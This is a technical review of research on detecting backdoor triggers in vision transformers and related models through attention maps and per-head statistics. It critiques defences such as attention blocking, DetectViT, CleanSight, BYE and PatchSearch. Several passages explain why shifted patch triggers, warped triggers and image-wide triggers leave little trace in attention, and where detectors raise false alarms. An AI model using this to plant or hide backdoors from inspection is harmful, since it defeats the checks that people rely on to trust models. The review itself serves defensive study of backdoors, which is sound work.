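A defender doesn't know which images contain triggers and has to cover the hottest region of every image. On clean images this region tends to lie on the object, and covering it lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points for ViT-Base, 7.5 for CaiT and between 10 and 13 for the convolutional networks. It is unclear how much of the loss is due to the square's position, since some networks may lose accuracy wherever a black square is placed. A randomly placed square would have been a useful control, but Subramanya and colleagues report one only for the warped trigger, where blocking helped much less. The defence also doubles the inference time because it runs the model twice on each image.

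The defender must also guess the size of the trigger. In the main experiment the black square was exactly as large as the trigger, which a real defender would not know. Subramanya and colleagues varied the square's side from 10 to 70 pixels on the same attack. Blocking worked best at 30 pixels, the true size, but attack success was below the undefended level at the other sizes too. (The preprint claims an improvement only for "almost all" sizes.) Accuracy on clean images of the attacked classes changed little. A rough guess therefore seems to be enough for a single square trigger. The tests did not cover attacks with several small triggers or one much larger than 70 pixels.

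Training can recover some of the lost accuracy. One variant, Attn Blocking, covers the most important 30 by 30 pixel region of each training image with a black patch, so the model learns to classify objects with a part missing. Another, Token drop, removes the tokens for that region instead, which is possible because a transformer can process a shorter sequence.

| ViT-Base training | Accuracy on attacked classes, no blocking (%) | Accuracy on attacked classes, with blocking (%) | Attack success, no blocking (%) | Attack success, with blocking (%) |
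|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.40 | 73.20 | 61.4 | 16.4 |
| Attn Blocking | 79.80 | 76.40 | 59.0 | 12.6 |
| Token drop | 88.33 | 82.67 | 42.0 | 8.0 |

Attn Blocking gives a small improvement in every column. Token drop looks far better, but its numbers probably come from a different set of classes. An average over ten classes with 50 images each must be a multiple of 0.2, and 88.33 is not. If so, some of the eleven-point gain in accuracy could be due to easier classes.

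These numbers don't measure how well the map detects triggers. Every image has a hottest region, even without a trigger, and the defence covers that region without checking whether it is one. A detector could flag each image whose label changes after blocking. The averages for ViT-Base imply that it would flag at least 45% of the triggered images and at least 2.1% of the clean ones. Both rates could be much higher, since the averages count only net changes.

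### Would plain rollout have found the trigger?

These results are for gradient rollout, averaged over the heads, and do not apply to plain rollout. When the attack succeeds, the model predicts the attacker's class, so the gradient map highlights whatever supports that wrong answer. Plain rollout does not use the predicted class, and in this experiment it would also have left out the poisoned final layer.

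No published study appears to have tested plain rollout on triggers at known positions, or compared mean, maximum and minimum fusion on them. The closest evidence, from images without triggers, is discouraging. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of heat-map methods, found that plain rollout on a ViT-Base was highly stable but produced nearly flat maps that did not localise anything. Flat maps are easily stable because little in them can change. A strong trigger might still stand out against such a background.

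Huang and colleagues report that nearly all heads attend to a prominent patch trigger, and in that case averaging the heads would not dilute it. The worry from the four-head example, where only one head responded to the trigger, would then apply mainly to weaker triggers. An experiment could show whether dilution or this agreement among heads has the larger effect in a full rollout over 12 layers. It would take little effort because the code for the attack and the heat maps is public, and someone could rerun the ten class pairs with each fusion rule and a few discard ratios.

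### A visible square that attention misses

A clearly visible trigger can still leave little trace in the attention. In *You Are Catching My Attention* (2023), which introduced the BadViT attack, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary white squares in different positions. They averaged the attention maps of all layers in DeiT-T, the smallest DeiT model. Averaging is simpler than rollout because it does not trace the weights back to the input.

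When the white square covered exactly one of the model's image patches, the attention on that patch rose significantly. The attention hardly changed when the square did not fill a patch or when the trigger was a picture blended over the whole image. BadViT's own trigger attracted attention strongly, but Yuan and colleagues designed it to do that, so the result is weak evidence about triggers in general.

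Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data in which 10% of the images were poisoned with a 16-pixel square. They placed the square either in the top left corner, where it fills one patch, or 8 pixels further right and down, where it covers a quarter of each of four patches. The square still worked as a trigger when it was misaligned with the patches.

| Model | Attack success, aligned square (%) | Attack success, shifted square (%) |
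|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 96.29 | 91.07 |
| DeiT-S | 96.30 | 94.04 |
| ResNet-18 | 91.53 | 92.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.08 | 94.58 |

Shifting the square lowers the attack's success rate by a few points on the two transformers and not at all on the convolutional networks, which fits the idea that a transformer is more sensitive to a trigger that fills a patch. But the shifted square still fooled DeiT-T on 91% of the images. An inspector who relied on the averaged attention map could find nothing unusual at the white square, even though the square is visible in the image and the attack succeeded.

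The good results on ViT-Base are consistent with this, because the trigger there was larger. A 30-pixel square fully covers at least one 16-pixel patch in 225 of its 256 possible alignments with the grid, or 88%. Subramanya and colleagues therefore tested almost no triggers of the kind that attention missed in DeiT-T. Gradient rollout might find those too, since it adds information about the class. Testing this would require triggers smaller than about two patches across.

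The attention evidence from Yuan and colleagues is also thin. They give example maps but no score over many images, and the caption names only the architecture, so it is unclear whether a clean or a backdoored DeiT-T produced each map. A white square that fills a patch is unusual in a photograph, so a clean model might attend to it just as much. Running the same aligned and shifted squares through both a clean and a backdoored DeiT-T would show whether the backdoor changes the attention.

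## Do images that look clean show any shift in attention?

An image can look clean because it has no trigger, because its trigger is invisible to people, or because it is a poisoned training image with a correct label and only slight alterations. The evidence differs in each case, and little of it comes from vision transformers.

### Images without a trigger

The backdoors in TrojViT and in the ViT-Base of Subramanya and colleagues cannot shift attention on clean images, because those attacks leave the attention layers unchanged. An attacker who trains the whole network changes those layers too. That training rewards correct labels on clean images, but it doesn't require the attention on those images to stay the same.

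The most direct measurement comes from language models. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, compared clean and backdoored versions of BERT, a transformer that reads text, on the task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The attacker inserts a trigger, such as the meaningless word "tq", to get the wrong answer. For each token *j* in a sentence of *n* tokens, they computed the average attention it receives from all tokens:

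$$c_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{ij}$$

They averaged this over all heads, and then separately over the 1% of heads with the highest values.

| Tokens measured | All heads, clean model | All heads, backdoored model | Top 1% of heads, clean model | Top 1% of heads, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of a clean sentence | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Trigger in a triggered sentence | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.210 | 0.890 |
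| Other tokens in a triggered sentence | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The first row of the table is weak evidence for Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that attention on clean sentences "remains normal" in a backdoored model, though the conclusion may well be true. Each row of an attention matrix adds up to one, so the values *c<sub>j</sub>* of a sentence also add up to one. Their mean is therefore always 1/*n*, whether the model gives all its attention to a single word or spreads it evenly.

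The published numbers fit this explanation. For a sentence of 25 tokens, 1/*n* is 0.04. In the backdoored model, attention of 0.125 on the trigger and 0.037 on each of 24 other tokens adds up to 1.01, so the averages seem to cover every token. The 0.071 for the top heads is 1/14, which any head would give on a sentence of 14 tokens. The two models therefore probably agree on clean sentences because of sentence length. A better test would compare their attention token by token.

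*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), a dissertation that includes the same analysis, has two results that arithmetic does not guarantee. The first is an example of one head in a backdoored model, which attends to the meaningful word "brilliant" in a clean sentence but shifts its attention to the trigger "entirely" when the attacker adds it. The second is a set of plots of how much attention each head gives to punctuation and to the markers at the start and end of the text. Lyu could not easily see a difference between clean and backdoored models in these plots, but this is a judgement by eye, and the caption does not specify whether the sentences contained triggers.

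The attacks behind those plots also manipulated attention directly, with an extra training term that rewards randomly chosen heads for attending to the trigger. Lyu and colleagues argue that attention on clean sentences stays normal because the term applies only to sentences containing the trigger. But the same weights process both kinds of sentence, so training on triggered sentences can also change attention on clean ones.

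The table is much more informative about triggers. In the clean model, the inserted word gets 0.042, about the same as any other token, so it does not attract attention just by being odd. In the backdoored model it gets 0.125, so the backdoor must cause the difference. Yuan and colleagues did not include this control when they tested white squares on DeiT-T.

Averaging over heads hides most of the effect. Attention to the trigger rises by 0.083 on average across all heads, but by 0.68 in the top 1%. If a tenth of the heads gave the trigger 0.89 and the backdoor did not affect the rest, the overall average would be about 0.125. Even in the clean model, the top heads give the trigger 0.210. Selecting the highest values raises their average in any model, so a detector that uses the top heads needs a clean baseline.

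It is uncertain how far this carries over to images. There seems to be no published measurement of this kind for vision transformers. In the closest work, on convolutional networks, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) used Grad-CAM in *SoK* to compare backdoored networks with clean ones. The maps of clean images looked mostly the same in both. However, the researchers adapted pretrained networks to new tasks, which typically involves freezing the convolutional layers. If they froze those layers here, both networks computed identical features, and the maps could differ only through the gradients.

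Many other comparisons don't include a clean model. For example, *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) shows heat maps for a clean and a poisoned input to a language model, and treats the clean one as the model's standard behaviour. These maps can show a shift between the two inputs, but not whether the backdoor has already changed the map of the clean input.

The same problem applies to the low false positive rates, from 0.17% to 5.94%, that Huang and colleagues report for their detector on clean images in attacked vision transformers. They set the detector's thresholds by running other clean images through the same attacked model, so if the backdoor had changed attention in a similar way on all clean images, the thresholds would have changed too. The highest rate is for TrojViT, which does not change the attention layers, so those false alarms would also occur in the clean model.

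A proper test would compare the attention maps of two vision transformers on the same clean images, with both models trained from the same starting weights but only one trained with the poisoned images. It would also need a second clean model trained with a different random seed, because the maps of two clean models will also differ. Only a difference larger than theirs would point to the backdoor.

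### Test images with an invisible trigger

Subramanya and colleagues tested their blocking defence on WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly. As with the patch trigger, they covered the part of the image where ViT-Base's gradient rollout values were highest. This time they also covered a random region as a control.

| Region covered | Attack success (%) | Successful attacks out of 500 | Accuracy on clean images of the attacked classes (%) |
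|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 209 | 63.2 |
| Random | 39.6 | 198 | 64.0 |
| Hottest | 36.0 | 180 | 63.4 |

The counts assume the same ten class pairs with 50 validation images each. This fits the percentages, which are all multiples of 0.2. Covering the hottest region stopped 29 of the 209 successful attacks, or 14%. On the hidden-trigger attack, where the trigger is a visible square at test time, the same defence stopped 73%.

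The map's contribution is the gap between the hottest and the random region, 3.6 percentage points, or 18 images. If the two conditions had used separate sets of 500 images, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points, and a gap of 3.6 could easily be chance. Because they used the same images, the gap would be significant at the usual 5% level if the two black squares led to different outcomes on no more than about 84 images. The published table has only averages, so a reader can't check this.

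The gap is weak evidence that the heat map helps at all, partly because the control depends on where the random squares landed. Another draw could have changed its result by a few images. The 500 images also come from only ten class pairs, and attacks on different pairs can behave very differently. With the patch trigger, Subramanya and colleagues found success rates on ViT-Base between 32% and 84%. If most of the 18 images came from one or two pairs, the result would be little evidence about warped images in general.

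Even a real gap would not mean that the map had located the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues say that covering the highlighted region weakens the attack because that region contributes most to the attacker's label, but the region could be part of the object. WaNet warps the whole image, so any region the map highlights would contain some of the trigger.

This model is also less accurate on clean images of the attacked classes, at 63.2% compared with 77.4% for the ViT-Base with the hidden-trigger backdoor. One possible reason is that the frozen layers barely distinguish a warped lighter from an ordinary one. If the attacker trains the final layer to label warped lighters "bee", that layer may also give the label to some ordinary lighters. Part of the 41.8% would then come from images that get the attacker's label even without warping, and a map for "bee" that highlights the lighter would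 be correct.

There is also a mathematical reason why a trigger that covers the whole image may not show up. Suppose the CLS token gives patch *j* the attention weight *a<sub>j</sub>*, and the trigger adds *δ<sub>j</sub>* to that patch's score before the softmax. The new weight is

$$a'_j=\frac{a_j\,e^{\delta_j}}{\sum_k a_k\,e^{\delta_k}}$$

If the trigger raises every score by the same amount, the factor cancels and the weights stay exactly as they were. (If it raises only the patches' scores and not the CLS token's own, the patches gain attention from the CLS token, but their brightness relative to each other is unchanged.)

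Suppose 196 patches have equal attention weights of about 0.5% each, leaving out the CLS token's own weight. A patch trigger that adds 2 to the attention scores of four patches raises their combined weight from 2% to 13%, making each more than seven times as bright as each of the others. A distributed trigger that adds 2 to all 196 scores doesn't change the map, but it could still change the classification through the value vectors.

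A real warp changes patches that contain edges more than patches of clear sky, where moving the pixels changes almost nothing. The largest changes are therefore likely to be on outlines and textures, often on the object, where the attention map of a clean image may already be bright. An experimenter with both versions of the image could subtract one map from the other and add up the differences, but an inspector with only the warped image would see a map that highlights the object, as usual.

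Spreading the shift over more patches also makes it fainter. In the example, the patch trigger moved 11 percentage points of attention onto four patches. If a distributed trigger moved the same amount from one half of the grid to the other, each patch would change by less than a quarter of its original weight. That would be hard to notice in a photograph's attention map, where some patches are normally several times brighter than others.

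Huang and colleagues describe the effect of a blended trigger as the sum of many faint contributions from across the image, to which the attention heads respond unevenly. Comparing heads may reveal this unevenness even if a fused map does not.

### Poisoned training images with correct labels

Attention maps of a suspect dataset's training images cannot reveal the trigger of a hidden-trigger attack, because the images don't contain it. Each poisoned image is a real picture of the target class with slight pixel changes.

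Those changes make the image's internal features resemble those of a triggered picture, but the attacker doesn't constrain the attention that produces them. The poisoned image's attention map could resemble that of the original picture, that of the triggered one, or neither. An unusual map might be a sign that something is wrong with the image, but it could not show what the trigger looks like. Subramanya and colleagues print several of these poisoned images next to clean ones but draw heat maps only of test images. No published study seems to have drawn attention maps of the poisoned images. A researcher could easily compare the maps of a poisoned image and its original in a clean model, but a defender has only the poisoned image.

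In *Vision Transformers Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, a University of Oregon thesis, Peery (2023) used attention rollout on training images to design an attack. The attack makes a small DeiT model misclassify one chosen test image. That image is left unaltered, so there is no trigger and no backdoor in the sense used here. Peery computed the rollout map of each training image in a clean model and altered only the patches with the highest shares of attention. Limiting the number of patches weakened the attack. Choosing them by rollout partly made up for this, but choosing which images to alter helped more.

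Peery did not use rollout to detect the altered images, but doing so may be difficult because the alterations are in the patches that were already brightest in the original image's attention map. If the poisoned image's map is bright in the same places, it would look normal even though it highlights the patches that the attacker changed.

Heat maps are much more useful if the training images contain a visible trigger. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) describes PatchSearch, a method for models that learn from unlabelled images. The attacker pastes a 50 by 50 pixel trigger onto pictures of the target class, and the model learns to associate the two. As few as 650 of about 127,000 training images have the trigger, so people are unlikely to find it by chance.

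PatchSearch first trains a model on the suspect data and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their features, which replace the missing class labels. It then uses Grad-CAM to find the part of each image that most ties it to its cluster. PatchSearch cuts out the square that Grad-CAM highlights most strongly, pastes it onto 1,000 other images, and counts how many of them move to the original image's cluster. A trigger should move many more images than a piece of an ordinary object. To save time, PatchSearch scores only a few images per cluster and repeatedly drops the least suspicious clusters. Finally, it trains a classifier on the 20 highest-scoring squares and removes every training image in which the classifier detects something similar.

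Pasting the square elsewhere solves a problem with the blocking defence, which covers the hottest region of every image without checking whether it is a trigger. In PatchSearch, the heat map only suggests a candidate. The results for a ViT-Base were good:

| Share of training images poisoned | Poisoned images removed (%) | Removed images that were poisoned (%) | Attack success without PatchSearch (%) | Attack success with PatchSearch (%) |
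|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.8 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.0% | 99.0 | 59.5 | 51.2 | 1.5 |

About half of the removed images were clean, but losing them hardly matters in such a large dataset. At the lower poisoning rate, the new model's accuracy on clean images was 70.2%, compared with 70.6% for the backdoored model.

A defender cannot tell from the number of images PatchSearch removes whether there was an attack. On a dataset with no poisoned images, it removed about 6,000, far more than the roughly 1,600 it removed at the lower poisoning rate. This is probably because the classifier always trains on the 20 highest-scoring squares, even if none of them is a trigger. The defender would have to look at those squares or check how many images they move to another cluster.

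PatchSearch also depends on how well the model it uses has learned the backdoor. On a ResNet-18 trained with one of the self-supervised methods, the attack succeeded only 14.2% of the time, and Tejankar and colleagues found it too weak for PatchSearch to detect. They used a ViT-Base instead to clean that network's training data.

PatchSearch worked best when the square it cut out was close to the trigger's true size. A defender can estimate the trigger's size by trying several sizes and picking the one at which the scores vary most relative to their average, since at a wrong size most images score about the same.

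Tejankar and colleagues say their method assumes a patch trigger smaller than the objects in the images. A square cut from a warped image would contain only a small piece of the warp. A square cut from a hidden-trigger image would contain some of the slight pixel changes that the attacker computed for the whole image, and pasting it onto other images would probably not move many of them to a new cluster.

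## Do statistics on separate attention heads detect triggered images better than one fused map?

A program that only has to detect triggered images doesn't need a heat map, so it can keep a model's attention heads separate and compare them. DetectViT, a detector by Huang and colleagues, does this by computing two scores for each image from attention weights that the model produces anyway. It flags the image if either score is unusually high. It needs no training data, class labels or knowledge of the trigger, but it doesn't locate the trigger.

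### How the heads react to a trigger

Huang and colleagues expect the heads to attend to different parts of a clean image and to focus about equally sharply. They describe two ways a trigger disturbs this. In complete hijacking, a prominent patch trigger draws nearly all heads to the same small region. In partial hijacking, a blended trigger, which covers the whole image faintly, affects the heads unequally. Some spread their attention over nearly all the patches, while others concentrate on the few where the pattern is strongest.

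In text models, too, the attention patterns of different heads become more alike on triggered inputs. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, planted backdoors in the language model Llama 2 and compared the attention patterns of pairs of heads. For one attack, the most similar 1% of pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.91 on clean texts and above 0.99 on triggered ones, where 1 means identical patterns.

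However, a backdoor may not affect every head. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, studied a model that matches images with captions. The affected heads were mostly in the last layer, but other heads in that layer were unaffected, and some kept their normal roles, such as responding to colour or location.

This doesn't rule out complete hijacking. He and colleagues measured what each head contributes to the image's representation, which depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. DetectViT uses only the attention weights and can flag an image if the heads converge in a single layer.

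### The two scores

DetectViT starts with the CLS token's row of attention weights in each head. It drops the CLS token's weight on itself and rescales the rest to add up to one. The result for head *h* is a vector *a<sub>h</sub>* that gives each patch's share of the attention.

Within each layer, DetectViT compares every pair of heads by cosine similarity. This is 1 if the two heads distribute their attention identically and 0 if they attend to entirely different patches. The similarity score is the average over all pairs, taken from the layer where that average is highest:

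$$S_{\mathrm{cons}}=\max_{\text{layers}}\;\frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{h<h'}\frac{a_h\cdot a_{h'}}{\lVert a_h\rVert\,\lVert a_{h'}\rVert}$$

*H* is the number of heads in a layer. ViT-Base has 12, which makes 66 pairs. DeiT-T, one of the tested models, has only three heads and so three pairs.

To detect partial hijacking, DetectViT measures how widely each head spreads its attention, using entropy:

$$E_h=-\sum_i a_{h,i}\,\ln a_{h,i}$$

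The entropy is 0 if a head puts all its attention on one patch and ln 196 ≈ 5.28 if it spreads it evenly over 196 patches. The variance score measures how much the entropies of a layer's heads differ, again taking the layer with the highest value:

$$S_{\mathrm{var}}=\max_{\text{layers}}\;\mathrm{Var}_h(E_h)$$

Huang and colleagues find the normal values of each score by running 128 photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures, through the suspect model. They set each score's threshold at *μ* + 3*σ*, where *μ* is its mean and *σ* its standard deviation over these photographs.

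### What averaging the heads removes

Suppose that a layer has four heads and the image has only four patches. The heads could divide their attention in any of these ways:

| Attention of the four heads | Mean map | Similarity score | Variance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on a different patch | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| All spread evenly | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Two spread evenly, one on patches 1 and 2, one on patches 3 and 4 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
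| All on patch 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three of these arrangements have the same mean, so neither the head-averaged map nor a rollout computed from it can distinguish them, although DetectViT's scores can.

However, the mean map clearly shows complete hijacking, because it is bright at patch 1 when all heads attend there. The similarity score is less specific, because it is also 1 when every head spreads its attention evenly. A fused map may therefore be just as useful for detecting a conspicuous patch trigger. Statistics on separate heads should help most when a trigger changes how the heads differ without making any one patch stand out.

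In real models, heads are less diverse on clean images than Huang and colleagues' account suggests. In the three models with patch-trigger backdoors, the average similarity between heads, measured in the layer where it peaks, is 0.84 to 0.93 on clean images and rises to between 0.98 and 1.00 on triggered images.

One reason may be that heads can attend to the same object but extract different information from it. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) matched text descriptions to the outputs of 64 late heads in CLIP and found that some heads had specific semantic roles. For example, a head that responds to colour and one that responds to shape could both attend to the same bird.

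The heads also differ in how sharply they focus. In the model with a blended-trigger backdoor, the average variance of the heads' entropies peaks at 1.04 on clean images and 2.26 on triggered ones, which correspond to standard deviations of about 1.0 and 1.5. Even on clean images the heads differ considerably, since a difference of 1.0 in entropy means that one head effectively covers 2.7 times as many patches as another.

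### What DetectViT catches

Huang and colleagues tested four main attacks, adding a trigger to 5% of the test images for each. BadViT and TrojViT target image classifiers, and BadCLIP targets CLIP. BadVision targets the vision transformer inside LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images in words, and makes LLaVA-1.5 mention a plane that isn't in the image. The table also gives the true positive rates for each score on its own.

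| Attack | Trigger | Similarity only: true positives (%) | Variance only: true positives (%) | Both: true positives (%) | Both: false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | One image patch in the corner | 100 | 80.35 | 100 | 1.58 |
| TrojViT | Several patches, placed separately for each image | 90.40 | 44.20 | 90.80 | 5.94 |
| BadCLIP | 32-pixel square in the centre | 100 | 89.52 | 100 | 0.17 |
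| BadVision | Pattern blended over the whole image | 0 | 96.00 | 96.00 | 3.00 |

The variance score catches 96% of BadVision images, while the similarity score catches none. This is the best evidence that a blended trigger can leave a trace in the differences between heads. The 96% comes from only 100 triggered images, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 90% to 98%.

The variance score also catches most of the BadViT and BadCLIP images, so the two kinds of hijacking are not entirely distinct. Both scores can be high at once. Suppose one head puts all its attention on the trigger, and another puts 60% there and spreads the rest evenly over 195 other patches. Their cosine similarity is 0.999, because the brightest patch dominates the calculation, but their entropies are far apart, at 0 and 2.78.

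Using both scores covers more kinds of trigger but adds false alarms. For BadCLIP, the similarity score alone catches every triggered image, with a false positive rate of 0.02%. Adding the variance score raises that rate to 0.17%.

The perfect results are for favourably placed triggers, each of which exactly fills one of the model's image patches. BadViT's trigger is the size of one patch and sits in the corner. The BadCLIP model cuts a 224-pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of 32-pixel patches, so a 32-pixel square in the centre fills the middle patch. Huang and colleagues don't test their detector on the same triggers shifted off the grid, where Yuan and colleagues' white square attracted hardly any extra attention.

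They did test five further attacks and caught between 93.4% and 99.4% of the triggered images, with false positive rates from 0.64% to 7.11%. One of these attacks, DRUPE, uses a patch trigger but trains the model to keep the features of triggered images close to normal. The variance score detected nearly all of its triggered images, so a trigger's appearance doesn't reliably predict which score will rise.

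Another of the five attacks targets CLIP by blending an optimised pattern over the whole image, and DetectViT caught 99.08% of its triggered images. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* reports that image-wide triggers act mainly through the MLPs, but apparently they can still shift attention enough for an attention-based detector to catch them, even if that shift contributes little to the wrong answer.

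None of the nine attacks warps the image as WaNet does or uses the hidden-trigger method of Saha and colleagues. Subramanya and colleagues tested the blocking defence on WaNet and the hidden-trigger attack, so the two sets of detection rates can't be compared directly.

All the DetectViT results come from its developers, and no other group seems to have published a replication, although the code is public. The developers' tests remove one score at a time but don't include a version of DetectViT that averages the heads. None of the five comparison detectors uses attention weights either. The results therefore show that per-head statistics can detect triggers, but not how much better they are than a statistic computed from a fused map. Anyone with the code could find out by computing the entropy of the mean map for the same images.

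### How many of the alarms are false?

If the scores of clean images follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of them should exceed a threshold three standard deviations above the mean. With two scores, the false positive rate should be at most about 0.27%. Of the four main attacks, only BadCLIP's rate is that low.

The calibration images seem to be the main cause. Huang and colleagues checked how closely the scores of the clean test images follow a bell curve, using the similarity score for patch triggers and the variance score for BadVision. At most 0.91% of the images scored more than three standard deviations from their own mean, in either direction. But thresholds set on iNaturalist gave false positive rates of 4.22% for TrojViT and 3.00% for BadVision on the same scores. The scores of plant and animal photographs evidently aren't close enough to those of other images to set thresholds this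 far from the mean.

Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration with seven collections of photographs, using 64 or 128 images from each. True positive rates hardly changed, never falling below 88.6%, but false positive rates varied widely across the 14 settings:

| Attack | Default setting (%) | Lowest (%) | Median (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 1.58 | 1.58 | 3.8 | 10.37 |
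| TrojViT | 5.94 | 3.66 | 9.4 | 20.33 |
| BadCLIP | 0.17 | 0.17 | 6.6 | 9.20 |
| BadVision | 3.00 | 0.16 | 3.1 | 9.15 |

The 0.17% for BadCLIP, which also appears in the abstract, is the lowest of the paper's 14 results, and the median is almost 40 times higher. Calibrating with 128 images instead of 64 lowered the false positive rate in 24 of 28 comparisons, but the choice of image collection often mattered more. No collection was best for every attack. For example, PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, gave the lowest rate for BadVision and some of the highest for TrojViT.

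These differences in false positive rate matter a great deal when triggers are rare. If one image in 10,000 contains a trigger, a rate of 0.17% means about 17 false alarms for each triggered image, a rate of 5.94% means about 594, and a rate of 20.33% means more than 2,000.

The false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% for half the alarms to be genuine. The TrojViT test has 9,500 clean images, so a detector with that rate would raise about one false alarm, too few to measure the rate reliably.

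A defender could probably reduce false alarms by calibrating on the images the model normally receives. This carries little risk if triggers are rare. If one image in 10,000 is triggered, a random sample of 128 has only a 1.3% chance of containing any triggered images. Flagged images could then go to a slower test. DetectViT suits the first screening because it takes only 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per image, and the model needs most of that time to process the image anyway.

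### A direct comparison with averaged heads

The only direct comparison between separate and averaged heads comes from models that answer questions about images. In these models, a vision transformer turns the image into tokens, and an adapter converts them for a language model, which processes them together with the question. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CleanSight, a defence against backdoors that an attacker plants by fine-tuning the adapter.

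Such an attack leaves the vision transformer unchanged, so its attention maps are the same in the clean and the backdoored model. CleanSight uses the language model's attention instead. For each head, it divides the attention on the image by the attention on the question:

$$r_h=\frac{\text{attention on the image tokens}}{\text{attention on the question tokens}}$$

In backdoored models, this ratio rises sharply when the image contains a trigger. Zhang and colleagues call this attention stealing, because attention shifts from the question to the image.

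For LLaVA-1.5, CleanSight collects the ratios from every head in three middle layers. It subtracts each head's mean over 200 clean images, divides by its standard deviation and combines the results into one distance:

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_h\left(\frac{r_h-\mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)^2}$$

It flags an image if this distance exceeds the 99th percentile for clean images.

Zhang and colleagues compared the per-head ratios with ratios averaged over the heads of each layer. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image scores higher than a random clean one. The per-head ratios had near-perfect AUROC in most layers and were more reliable than the averages.

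Averaging over heads can hide a trigger's effect on a single head. Suppose a layer has 32 heads whose ratios vary independently on clean images. The layer's distance *d* is then typically about 5.7. If a trigger raises one head's ratio by 10 standard deviations, *d* roughly doubles to 11.4, far outside the normal range. The average over all heads rises by only 1.8 of its own standard deviations, which could easily happen on a clean image.

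Averaging works better when all heads react weakly in the same direction. If the trigger raises every head's ratio by one standard deviation, the average rises by 5.7 of its own standard deviations, while the distance rises only from 5.7 to about 8, a little over three of its standard deviations. Separate heads work better when a few of them react strongly. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the backdoors they tested are closer to this second case, at least in the language model.

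CleanSight also works on WaNet's warped images. It hides suspicious image tokens from the later layers, but only in images it has flagged. It cut WaNet's success rate on a standard set of questions from 100% to 0%, so its detector must have flagged every image on which the attack would have worked.

If the same trigger raises all the patches' scores equally, an attention map over the image might not reveal it. The image as a whole can still gain attention from the question, and CleanSight measures that gain. DetectViT can't detect the gain because it rescales each head's attention over the patches to sum to one.

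But the drop in attack success doesn't show that CleanSight locates the trigger, because it may hide much of the image along with the trigger. In a flagged image, CleanSight hides every token that any head gives an attention weight above 0.0001. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so a head that spreads just 6% of its attention evenly over the image puts every token above that limit. In one test, Zhang and colleagues hid tokens this way in all images, without using the detector, and the model's score on clean images fell from 62.6% to 52.5%.

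They also poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples in their main experiments, which may have made the attention shift unusually strong. As with DetectViT, the results come from the developers, and no independent replication seems to exist.

### An entropy filter that averages the heads

Averaging heads doesn't always prevent detection. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) detects patch triggers in the same kind of model from the mean of all heads in each layer. Its method, Believe Your Eyes (BYE), looks for poisoned images in a fine-tuning dataset. It relies on attention collapse, the paper's term for when the model's attention on the image concentrates on the trigger.

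BYE first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, so that the model learns any backdoor. It then runs every training image through the model and computes the entropy of the mean attention map in each layer. A map concentrated on a trigger has low entropy. BYE keeps the layers where the entropies form two well-separated groups, averages each image's entropy across those layers, and removes the images in the low-entropy group. The defender then retrains the model on the remaining images.

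Rong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images with a black square whose side was one sixteenth of the image's shorter side. Across two models and four datasets, BYE found between 80.3% and 99.8% of the poisoned images, and between 92.4% and 99.9% of the images it removed were poisoned. Placing the square at random positions in one dataset made little difference. These results also come from the method's developers, who didn't test whether separate heads would have done better.

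The four-patch example suggests why a mean map works here. If a layer's heads normally attend to different places, their mean is spread out, and it becomes concentrated when they all attend to the trigger. When Rong and colleagues placed several triggers in each image, the share of removed images that were poisoned fell from 98.8% to 78.8%, probably because the attention was less concentrated. They tested only patch triggers, so it is unclear whether BYE could find a blended trigger.

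BYE doesn't need clean images for calibration because it compares the training images with each other. When Rong and colleagues replaced this comparison with a fixed entropy threshold, the F1 score fell from 87–100% to 27–72%. F1 combines the share of poisoned images found with the share of removals that were correct. But the comparison only works if there are enough poisoned images to form a group. Judging a single test image requires a threshold, and setting that threshold requires clean images similar to the test image.

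## What does it mean when a backdoored model's attention matches that on clean images?

Attention maps that look normal do not rule out a backdoor, and how strongly they count as evidence against one depends on what the inspector compared. A backdoored model's maps can match a clean model's exactly if the backdoor is in a part of the model that comes after attention. Maps for a clean and a triggered image can also match, even though the attention weights carry different content.

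### One image, two models

ViT-Base turns an image *x* into the final state of the CLS token, a vector *z*(*x*) of 768 numbers. The classifier then computes a score for each class *c*:

$$y_c(x)=u_c\cdot z(x)+b_c$$

Subramanya and colleagues trained only the classifier's weights, *u<sub>c</sub>* and *b<sub>c</sub>*. The attention matrices come earlier in the network, so the attack leaves all 144 of them unchanged.

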